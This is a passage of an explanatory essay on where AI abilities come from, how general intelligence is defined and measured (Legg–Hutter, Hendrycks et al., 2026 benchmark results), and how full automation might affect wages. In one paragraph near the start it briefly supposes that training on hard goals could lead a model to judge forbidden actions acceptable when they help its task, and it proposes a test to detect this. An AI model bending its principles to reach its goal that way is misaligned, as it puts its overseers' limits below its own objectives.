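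Marks and colleagues cite evidence both for and against the idea that later training can create new abilities. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which suggests that later training can't easily create an ability from nothing. The same year, Donoway and colleagues trained small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models did seem to acquire abilities from scratch. Minder and colleagues found that, in their setting, less than 1% of internal features existed only after later training. Many of these new features concern typical assistant behaviour, such as refusing requests. But the number of new features is a poor measure of their importance, because a single one could change a decision that matters.

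Marks and colleagues also report that their theory didn't seem to predict Claude's behaviour any worse during 2025, even though later training grew a great deal that year. They call this an intuition, not a measurement. They expect the argument from old abilities to weaken as later training grows further. They also think personas might fit AI less well if developers train it for work unlike anything people do, such as interpreting raw genomic data or running hundreds of factories at once.

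Selection can also work in small steps to reach solutions that the pretrained model would rarely produce. If a solution needs three unusual moves, and the pretrained model makes each one independently in 1% of attempts, it will make all three about once in a million attempts. If training rewards partial progress until each move occurs half the time, all three will occur together in one attempt in eight. Every move came from pretraining, but the combination may be one that nobody has written down. Similarly, AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre was new to grandmasters, even though they knew its parts.

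Researchers could therefore measure how often a model uses a method before and after reward training. If the pretrained model uses it with probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it. If the method appears in the pretrained model's attempts, reward training made an existing ability more reliable. If it doesn't appear in millions of attempts, reward training probably created a new ability, at least for practical purposes. Researchers would have to check the working as well as the answer, because a model that makes enough guesses will sometimes be right by luck.

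That would settle where an ability came from, but not whether it is human-like. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one pretrained model until they solve equally many problems, one by imitating human solutions and the other by reward alone. They could then give both copies and people new problems and compare their mistakes and, where they can be traced, their steps. If the reward-trained copy resembled people at least as closely as the other did, Silver and Sutton's expectation of non-human thinking would be wrong for that amount of training. If it grew less like people with every round of reward, the persona theory would be getting less accurate.

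Testing Pachocki's objection requires a different experiment. Researchers could ask a model whether an action is allowed in two versions of a situation that differ only in whether the model's task can succeed without that action. An agent with stable principles should give the same answer in both. If the model's answers increasingly differ as training on hard goals continues, the goal is distorting its reasoning. Researchers should also put both versions to people who have something of their own at stake, because their answers would probably differ too.

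## Can AI exceed human general intelligence?

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, but it can only play board games. Whether AI could surpass people more broadly depends on what general intelligence is, and researchers define it in ways that lead to different answers.

### What general intelligence means

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time. Legg and Hutter give each agent *π* a score:

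Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Σ sums over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so it is smaller for simpler environments. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

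Agents that prefer simple explanations score higher under the weights, as they do on intelligence tests. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because it fails in every environment except chess. A crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action, would score higher. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would do especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the maximum score. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows that the scale extends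 beyond human intelligence. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so nobody can work out the exact score of a person or a machine.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with people, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score, based on a theory that psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's results in different mental tests vary together. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

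| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores date from October 2025, so they don't describe the models of late 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI, also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

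Adding up the scores is also a problem because excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it could never learn a new colleague's name. Multiplying the scores instead would give GPT-5 zero, which seems too harsh. David Duffy, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compares models' poor memory to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that leaves people unable to form new memories, and argues that such deficits don't rule out general intelligence.

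A system could exceed people on Legg and Hutter's definition and still fall well short on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. For example, it might learn any simple game of symbols faster than a person can, but be unable to read, see or hear and have no information about history or science. Short programs can describe the games it is good at, so those games get most of the weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. The world that people see and hear would take an enormously long program to describe, so failing in it would barely lower the system's score. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, the same system would get nothing for general knowledge, reading and writing, vision or hearing, so it couldn't score above 60%.

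### Are people generally intelligent?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, thinks both definitions start from a mistake. He rejects the idea of general intelligence because human intelligence is itself specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He says people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, makes the same point about the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess compared with other people but far worse than an ordinary computer can be. The paper argues that people think their own intelligence is general because they can't perceive the problems they are unable to solve.

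Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any real system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that with enough time, memory and data, a brain could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build jumbo jets.

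Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is certainly tiny, since there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different rules for turning ten yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. But nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise its answers, and greater intelligence would not help. Chess supports LeCun's argument better because it has plenty of structure that computers exploit and people miss.

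LeCun's argument that human minds are specialised makes it more plausible that AI could surpass them, since a truly general mind would be harder to surpass. Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for systems that can learn to beat people at anything important people do, and can also do useful things people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no finite system could do well in every environment. But Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, sets no minimum score for intelligence, so a system could score higher than people without doing well everywhere.

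### Advantages of digital systems

None of these definitions treats the human level as a maximum, and computers have some advantages that biology doesn't offer.

Nerve cells can rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip's circuits switch billions of times a second. This ratio exaggerates the difference because a nerve cell does more than a switch, but computers can clearly get through far more material. Llama 3's training text probably contained a little over ten trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need over 200,000 years to read that much. Models depend on this speed because they learn much less from each word than children do.

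Computers also have far more working memory than people. LeCun cites the same two advantages, speed and memory, to explain why people lose to computers at chess.

Digital systems can also be copied exactly. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training another takes just as long. Once developers have trained a model, they can copy its parameters in minutes and run as many copies as they have chips for.

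Geoffrey Hinton has argued that copying also gives AI a better way to share knowledge than people have. Suppose two copies of a network study different material. Learning from medical records would raise one parameter by 0.02 in the first copy, and learning from chemistry papers would lower it by 0.01 in the second. A program can average the changes to each parameter and apply the result to both copies, so this parameter rises by 0.005 in both. Each copy then learns something from material it never saw. Developers already train large models in much this way, across thousands of chips. People have to share what they know through words or demonstrations, which is slow and conveys only part of a skill such as riding a bicycle.

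This method requires copies with matching parameters, so a model can't absorb what a differently built model knows by averaging the two. It also works during training, whereas most deployed models keep fixed parameters and don't learn permanently from their users. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories roughly reflects this. Exact copies also share the same weaknesses, so an attack that beats one copy of KataGo will beat them all, whereas human Go masters may not all fall for the same trick.

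### Can an imitator surpass its teachers?

Even a system that learns only by imitation can become better than its teachers, provided that it has many teachers who make different mistakes. Some people accept the advantages above but doubt that language models can use them to exceed people, because they assume that an imitator can be no better than whatever it imitates.

Suppose three judges each reach the right verdict 70% of the time, independently of each other. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. A majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one judge. But if all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

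*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between. If each of *N* judges is right with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the average correlation between whether one judge is right and whether another is, then the share of judges who are right has the variance

[*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*] × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With 100 independent judges and *p* = 0.7, the share who are right has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around 70%, so the majority is almost never wrong. If *ρ* is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 25 points, so the majority will be wrong on many questions, and increasing the number of judges to a million would hardly help.

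Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in chess. They trained small networks to predict the next move in online games played by people below a certain rating. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a network that plays each move as often as the players did can't do better than the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. But the network can instead play the move it assigns the highest probability, which works like a vote among the players. If 30 out of 100 weak players find the right move and the other 70 are spread evenly over ten bad ones, the right move wins with 30 votes to 7 for each bad move.

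Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they played this way. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves were less varied, and suggest that voting therefore helped less.

A rating of 1500 is still amateur level, and the networks were tiny by 2026 standards, so the study matters mainly because it refuted a general claim. Its conclusion was modest. Removing mistakes doesn't show that a model can find solutions no human expert could. For example, if 90% of grandmasters choose the weaker of two moves, a majority vote among them will choose it too.

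Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two further ways in which an imitator can surpass its teachers. First, it can learn which people to imitate on each subject. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates what people usually write about law will mostly imitate lawyers. Second, it can combine facts when no one person knows all of them. If one writer knows which company Maria works for and another knows which city that company is in, a model that learned from both might work out which city Maria works in.

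To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places, and trained the language model GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. When the experts specialised, the model could do well even though each knew at most a tenth of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Real people often share misconceptions and write confidently about subjects they don't understand, so training on real text will help less.

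The same problem limits how much developers can gain by taking the majority answer from several models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

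However, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer. Voting didn't reliably pick it out. In mathematics or programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can often identify correct answers, and reinforcement learning can then make them more frequent. AlphaZero surpassed people in this way without imitating anyone. The objection about imitation is therefore strongest in subjects such as politics or ethics, where nobody can reliably check the answers and people tend to make the same mistakes.

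### A claimed proof of impossibility

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make the stronger claim that no method of learning from data can produce human-level cognition in a realistic amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they imagine an engineer who has examples of how people behaved in various situations and wants a program that behaves similarly. They give the engineer ideal conditions, with error-free data, unbiased sampling and any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

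According to their proof, the task is still intractable, meaning the resources it needs grow astronomically as situations become more complex. For example, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about a million steps when *n* is 20 but about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100, so faster computers would make little difference.

Michael Guerzhoy disputes van Rooij and Guest's proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that their paper's introduction is about human behaviour, but the proof allows the examples to come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of those distributions may be impossibly hard to learn, but human behaviour need not be one of them. Similarly, no method can quickly break every cipher, but a cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet is easy to break. To repair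 the proof, van Rooij and Guest would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Guerzhoy thinks there are fundamental barriers to any such proof, but he doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible.

Human behaviour is probably not a worst case for learning, since models could hardly predict people's answers to common-sense questions as well as they do if they could learn nothing from examples of behaviour. Van Rooij and Guest could reply that these questions are short and simple, and that the difficulty grows with complexity. Even a valid proof would apply only to learning to behave as people do, and a system can surpass people at many things without behaving like them.

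### Evidence from 2026

Neither argument establishes a ceiling, and on some tests AI has gone from near zero to near perfect within little more than a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and had then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, after which Epoch declared the test saturated.

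The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections could explain part of the rise but not most of it. The problems cover so many specialised fields that probably no single mathematician could score as highly, but the problem-setters already knew the answer to every one.

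The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Legg and Hutter had in mind. It puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them, while the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. That September, the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the new model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's record of earlier events.

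The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, since every model gets the same harness for that score. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with good supporting software, which is similar to letting a person take notes. Neither score can show that AI exceeds people, because people already solve every environment. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

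Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but Forrester complains that he then turned to ten requirements of his own, some of which sound more like superintelligence. Huang and Marcus could agree on all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

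Research is a harder test than solving problems with known answers. The agent Gilestro describes found apparently new solutions to fewer than 1% of the Erdős problems it attempted. But it didn't run on GPT-6 Astra, and very few mathematicians could have done as well.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. This suggests that models can be better at carrying out research than at judging what makes it worthwhile. But the study covered only two papers, and the judges had already answered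 the same questions in their own way. NeurIPS also rejects most of the papers people submit.

Researchers have also tried to measure AI ability by how long a task would take a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR estimated about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. It says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a correction that same month had cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The newest estimates are therefore imprecise, but they don't show that models have reached a ceiling, because the measure became unstable as its tasks were becoming too short to test the newest models.

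### The dispute over human-level AI

Seven months before Huang's post, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They use the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they divide the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert achievement, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say the best language models have reached the expert level, and that it would be unfair to demand revolutionary discoveries because hardly any people make them.

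Their main principle is that we should judge machines by the standard we use for people. We don't look inside other people's heads before calling them intelligent. We don't rate a chess master lower for taking ten years to learn instead of one, so learning slowly doesn't make models less intelligent. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence, so models don't need bodies to be intelligent. The Oracle of Delphi would have counted as intelligent if it had answered every question correctly, even though it spoke only when asked.

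Others who compared models with people at about the same time came to the opposite conclusion. Hassabis said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026), though he later told a Google conference that AGI was possible within five years (The Decoder). Todd also answered no in *Do we already have AGI?*, because AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost everyone at others. Chen and colleagues require only "almost all" tasks, so the disagreement is partly about how many gaps an AGI can have.

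In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by what people can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. If the standard is human, it is reasonable to ask for the ability to plan how to move around a crowded kitchen. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues need another way to decide which tasks count. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding physical skills from the start and listing exactly what they test.

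Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. A large enough look-up table could in principle give the right reply to any typed message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He compares the inference to recognising fruit, which shoppers can usually do at a glance but should do more carefully if they know that someone has been making convincing fakes. He thinks a language model's behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same behaviour in a person, because engineers built the model to produce human-like text.

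Maudlin is right that behaviour can't define intelligence, and that it matters how a system came about. But we can also examine what happens inside it. Researchers have begun to do this with language models, and have found that they work through intermediate steps and plan rhymes in advance, which a look-up table wouldn't do. These findings don't settle whether models are generally intelligent, but they make the comparison with a look-up table less convincing.

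In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that training to predict tokens is a sufficient explanation of what language models do, so there is no need to add that they are intelligent. On this view, evidence for AGI would have to be behaviour that this mechanism can't explain. But no behaviour could meet this standard, because everything a language model writes comes from its predictions. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain, yet they would be as intelligent as before. Vannacci could answer that people don't need to meet the standard because the concept of intelligence comes from them. The argument would then depend on where the concept came from, and knowing the mechanism would be irrelevant.

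Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) make an argument in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that would apply to the *Nature* comment, though they do not mention it. They say that human intelligence is social and collective. No scientist works alone, and diverse, well-coordinated groups can outperform their best members. AI systems, by contrast, work in isolation and learn from a narrow sample of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten languages. Comparing a model with one person therefore leaves out most of what makes people intelligent.

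This sets a much higher standard. A model might know more than any individual and still be unable to design the jumbo jet that Hassabis mentions, which took thousands of people working together. But AI systems can now work together too, in groups of agents that exchange and check each other's answers. Language models also learn from the results of centuries of human cooperation, which are recorded in their training text.

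AI systems may lack the diversity that makes human groups effective. A thousand copies of one model can divide up a large project and work on it day and night, but they will tend to overlook the same problems. Developers could combine different models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from different developers share fewer mistakes. It also found that the overlap grows as models become more accurate, so the best models may gain the least from working together.

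## What economic obsolescence would involve

An employer choosing between a person and a machine compares cost as well as ability. AI could therefore surpass people at every task without making their work worthless, if it were expensive enough to run. If it were cheap enough, it could also sharply lower pay for work it does slightly worse than people. Several economists have set aside the debate over general intelligence, assumed that machines will eventually be able to do all or nearly all human work, and asked what would then happen to people's pay.

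### Jobs, wages and shares

People who say that AI will make workers obsolete may mean any of four things. Jobs could disappear. Wages could fall. Part of workers' share of national income could shift to the owners of machines, land and companies. Or wages could drop below subsistence, so that someone working full time couldn't afford food and shelter. Only the last is economic obsolescence, and the other three can happen without it.

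AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that farm machinery replaced most of the jobs in the economy while workers as a whole continued to thrive. It adds that households spend many times more on restaurant meals than on computers and software. Computers do an enormous amount of work, but so cheaply that they take up little of anyone's budget.

Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise. Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods a year and pays workers 60 of them. New machines then raise output to 300 and wages to 90. Labour's share has halved, from 60% to 30%, but workers can buy 50% more than before. Wages can also collapse without anyone losing a job, if everyone accepts a large pay cut to keep working.

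People would not necessarily be poor even if wages fell below subsistence. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this being true, but they are right to distinguish wages from welfare.

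### Workers and horses

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief expected machines to reduce and then end the need for human labour, as tractors had done with horses on farms. New technology did not create enough new work for horses, which makes them a good counterexample to the claim that it always does.

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, takes the comparison with horses seriously, although he is optimistic about people. Horses could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, but they were no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Smith explains that stabling and looking after a horse took urban land and people's time, both of which had become more valuable for other purposes. The price of feed wasn't the problem, because calories were getting cheaper.

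The comparison with horses also fails because horses owned nothing, so the gains from tractors went to people. Workers own houses, pensions and shares, and could own some of the machines that replace them. How much this would help depends on how much each person owns, and many own very little.

As long as people keep the vote, they can also elect governments that tax the owners of machines and share out the money. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider a future in which human expertise has lost its economic value. They think the central problem would be keeping democracy stable without a labour market that distributes income widely.

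Finally, people are also customers, and they may prefer some things to come from other people. They had no such preference for horses once vans could make deliveries. This preference matters more than the argument that companies must avoid impoverishing their own customers, which is weaker than it looks. Workers with no other income would stop buying when their wages stopped, but companies could sell to governments, to each other or to the people who own the machines.

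### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, a principle economists first used to explain trade between countries. It holds that two producers do best if each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least, even if one is better at everything.

In Smith's example, an AI can use a certain amount of computing to provide a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000 to the patient or to do electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200 or do engineering worth $20. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does the engineering, the total is $1,020. If they swap, it is $2,200, so the doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it.

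Smith's argument works because the world will only ever have a finite amount of computing, and human brains don't use any of it. If there were a spare processor for the appointment as well, the AI could do both jobs.

We can use the principle to work out who should do which work, but as the LessWrong post *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, it doesn't predict what the work will pay, how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

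An employer who can rent a processor won't pay a person more than the processor would cost for the same result. So for any work that an AI can do equally well,

wage for an hour's work ≤ *h* × *r*

where *h* is the number of processor hours needed to do what the person does in an hour, and *r* is the hourly rent. If the work takes 0.1 hours on a processor that rents at $2 an hour, the wage can't stay above $0.20. If computing is so scarce that the rent is $500, the ceiling is $50. The person has a comparative advantage in the same work in both cases, but could live on the pay in only one of them.

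In Smith's example, the AI would need a fifth of a processor's computing to match the human doctor's $200 appointment. If a processor rents for $2,000, that would cost $400, so the doctor is cheaper. Now suppose companies build so many processors that the most valuable use still unfilled is worth only $50. Nobody will pay much more than $50 to rent one, so matching the appointment will cost about $10.

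Smith anticipates this objection and replies that more AI makes society richer, that a richer society wants more of what AI produces, and that this demand keeps raising the value of computing. In a society with an income of $10 million per person, he suggests, people would readily pay $300 for a haircut. He is right that the rent never has to reach zero, but a rent above zero may not be enough to support a barber. Comparative advantage also doesn't determine whether demand for computing will grow faster than its supply.

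The ceiling also falls as AI becomes more efficient, because each task then needs less processor time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of doing a whole job fell that fast, a ceiling of $50 would drop to under $4 after one year and about 30 cents after two. This is an extreme case, because most jobs are harder to automate than such tests.

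Computing power is still scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. That is too few to replace the several billion people who work, even if the agents ran day and night. The same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models.

### Land and energy

Smith's optimism depends on AI being limited by something people don't need, such as processors, rather than by energy or land. If chips became easy to make and only energy limited AI, its owners might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith's smaller example is the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

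He thinks mass starvation is unlikely because governments would probably step in, and because energy isn't the main obstacle to making chips. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, even though energy prices have changed little. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added that it amounts to an argument for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

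Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that such shortages will probably win in the end. He starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

*L* is the amount of labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* stands for technology. The exponents *a* and *b* describe how much each input contributes. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is

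*a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*

AI that can do any job is equivalent to a huge increase in *L*. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 coming from land. If AI multiplies labour by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 40% of what it was, because ten times as many workers share the same factories and roads. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage recovers only to 79%, because the amount of land is fixed. Multiplying both labour and capital by a thousand would halve the original wage.

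Better technology could more than make up for this. In the tenfold case, *A* would have to rise by only 26%, and AI may well speed up invention. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AI can do every job. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of even 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, more AI workers on the same land will push wages down, as growing populations did for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

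In those centuries, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting shortage of labor pushed wages back up. With AI, the floor on wages becomes the cost of running a machine worker, which may be well below the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

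His long-run argument is hard to dispute if AI can do everything and the number of AI workers keeps growing, but the dates are much less certain. He thinks we are still far from the physical limits of technology, so if wages fall within a century, it would have to be for some other reason, such as invention slowing down early or AI workers multiplying faster than factories.

Smith and Barnett disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Smith claims only that good jobs are possible, and accepts that competition for energy could destroy them. Barnett accepts comparative advantage but denies that it guarantees a living wage. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, another reply to Smith, objects that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that do not hold when AI is very different from the trading partners the principle was meant for.

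### The race between automation and investment

Formal models can show when wages would turn from rising to falling. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into small tasks that require different amounts of computing, with machines taking over the easier tasks first. Its key assumption is that the economy requires every kind of task, so doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. People therefore remain valuable as long as some tasks still require them and there are plenty of machines to work alongside.

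In one example, the economy has ten units of machinery for every unit of labour. When machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%, there is as much machinery for each automated task as labour for each remaining one. Beyond that point, there isn't enough work that only people can do, so some people have to do work that machines also do, and they earn the same return as the machines.

By Korinek and Suh's formula, the wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level by the time machines can do about 82% of the tasks, then falls back to that level before they can do 91%. Wages alone would therefore be a poor guide to workers' future, because they are highest just before they collapse.

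Investment can delay the fall, because more machinery makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
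| AGI in five years | Machines can do everything after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Sudden burst | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some remain very hard to automate | Collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year |

In the 20-year scenario, the economy eventually grows 18% a year while wages stay flat, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. But even if wages collapse in this model, they don't necessarily fall below subsistence. Smith finds this reassuring because people lose the extra pay that came from their labour being scarce, but can still sell their labour.

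Korinek and Suh also tried adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which accounts for 10% of production. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about ten years, and workers are no longer scarce after 25. This supports Barnett's view that a fixed resource may matter more than whether a few tasks are still done only by people.

### Paying people what a computer would cost

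*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is an example of the first, and arts and crafts are examples of the second. In the model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

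Anyone who does the same work as machines then earns the wage ceiling, which is the value of the computing they save. People in supplementary jobs earn less than that, because employers would automate the work if it cost more.

Restrepo argues that specialisation between people and machines, which trade theory might seem to recommend, breaks down when one partner becomes much larger. By analogy, an island can't grow enough bananas for a continent. If the continent can grow its own, at whatever cost, it will, and the islanders will have to accept the continent's price.

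Labour's share of income falls to zero in the long run because total computing keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Several billion brains would then contribute almost nothing to the total. But he puts the present capacity of all computers at 10²¹, far less than those brains combined, so this limit could be a long way off, though software might need much less computing than a brain to do the same work.

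Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn more than before AI. If some of them withdrew to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to. Since a competitive economy already employs people where their work is most valuable, their wages outside the zone must add up to at least that much. The argument covers total wages, so some workers could still earn much less. Restrepo also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. But workers in a zone without AI would need land, and would have to outbid data centres for it.

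Restrepo accepts that other scarce resources, such as land, would weaken his result, but notes that people own those resources too. The combined income from wages and land would still rise even if wages fell, though this wouldn't help people who have only their labour to sell.

His model also shows why the change could be gradual in one occupation and abrupt in another. If computing is scarce, employers automate each kind of work only when it becomes worthwhile, and pay adjusts slowly. If computing is plentiful and only the software is missing, pay can drop suddenly when someone develops software for the last task that only people in that occupation could do.

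### Tasks that hold back the rest

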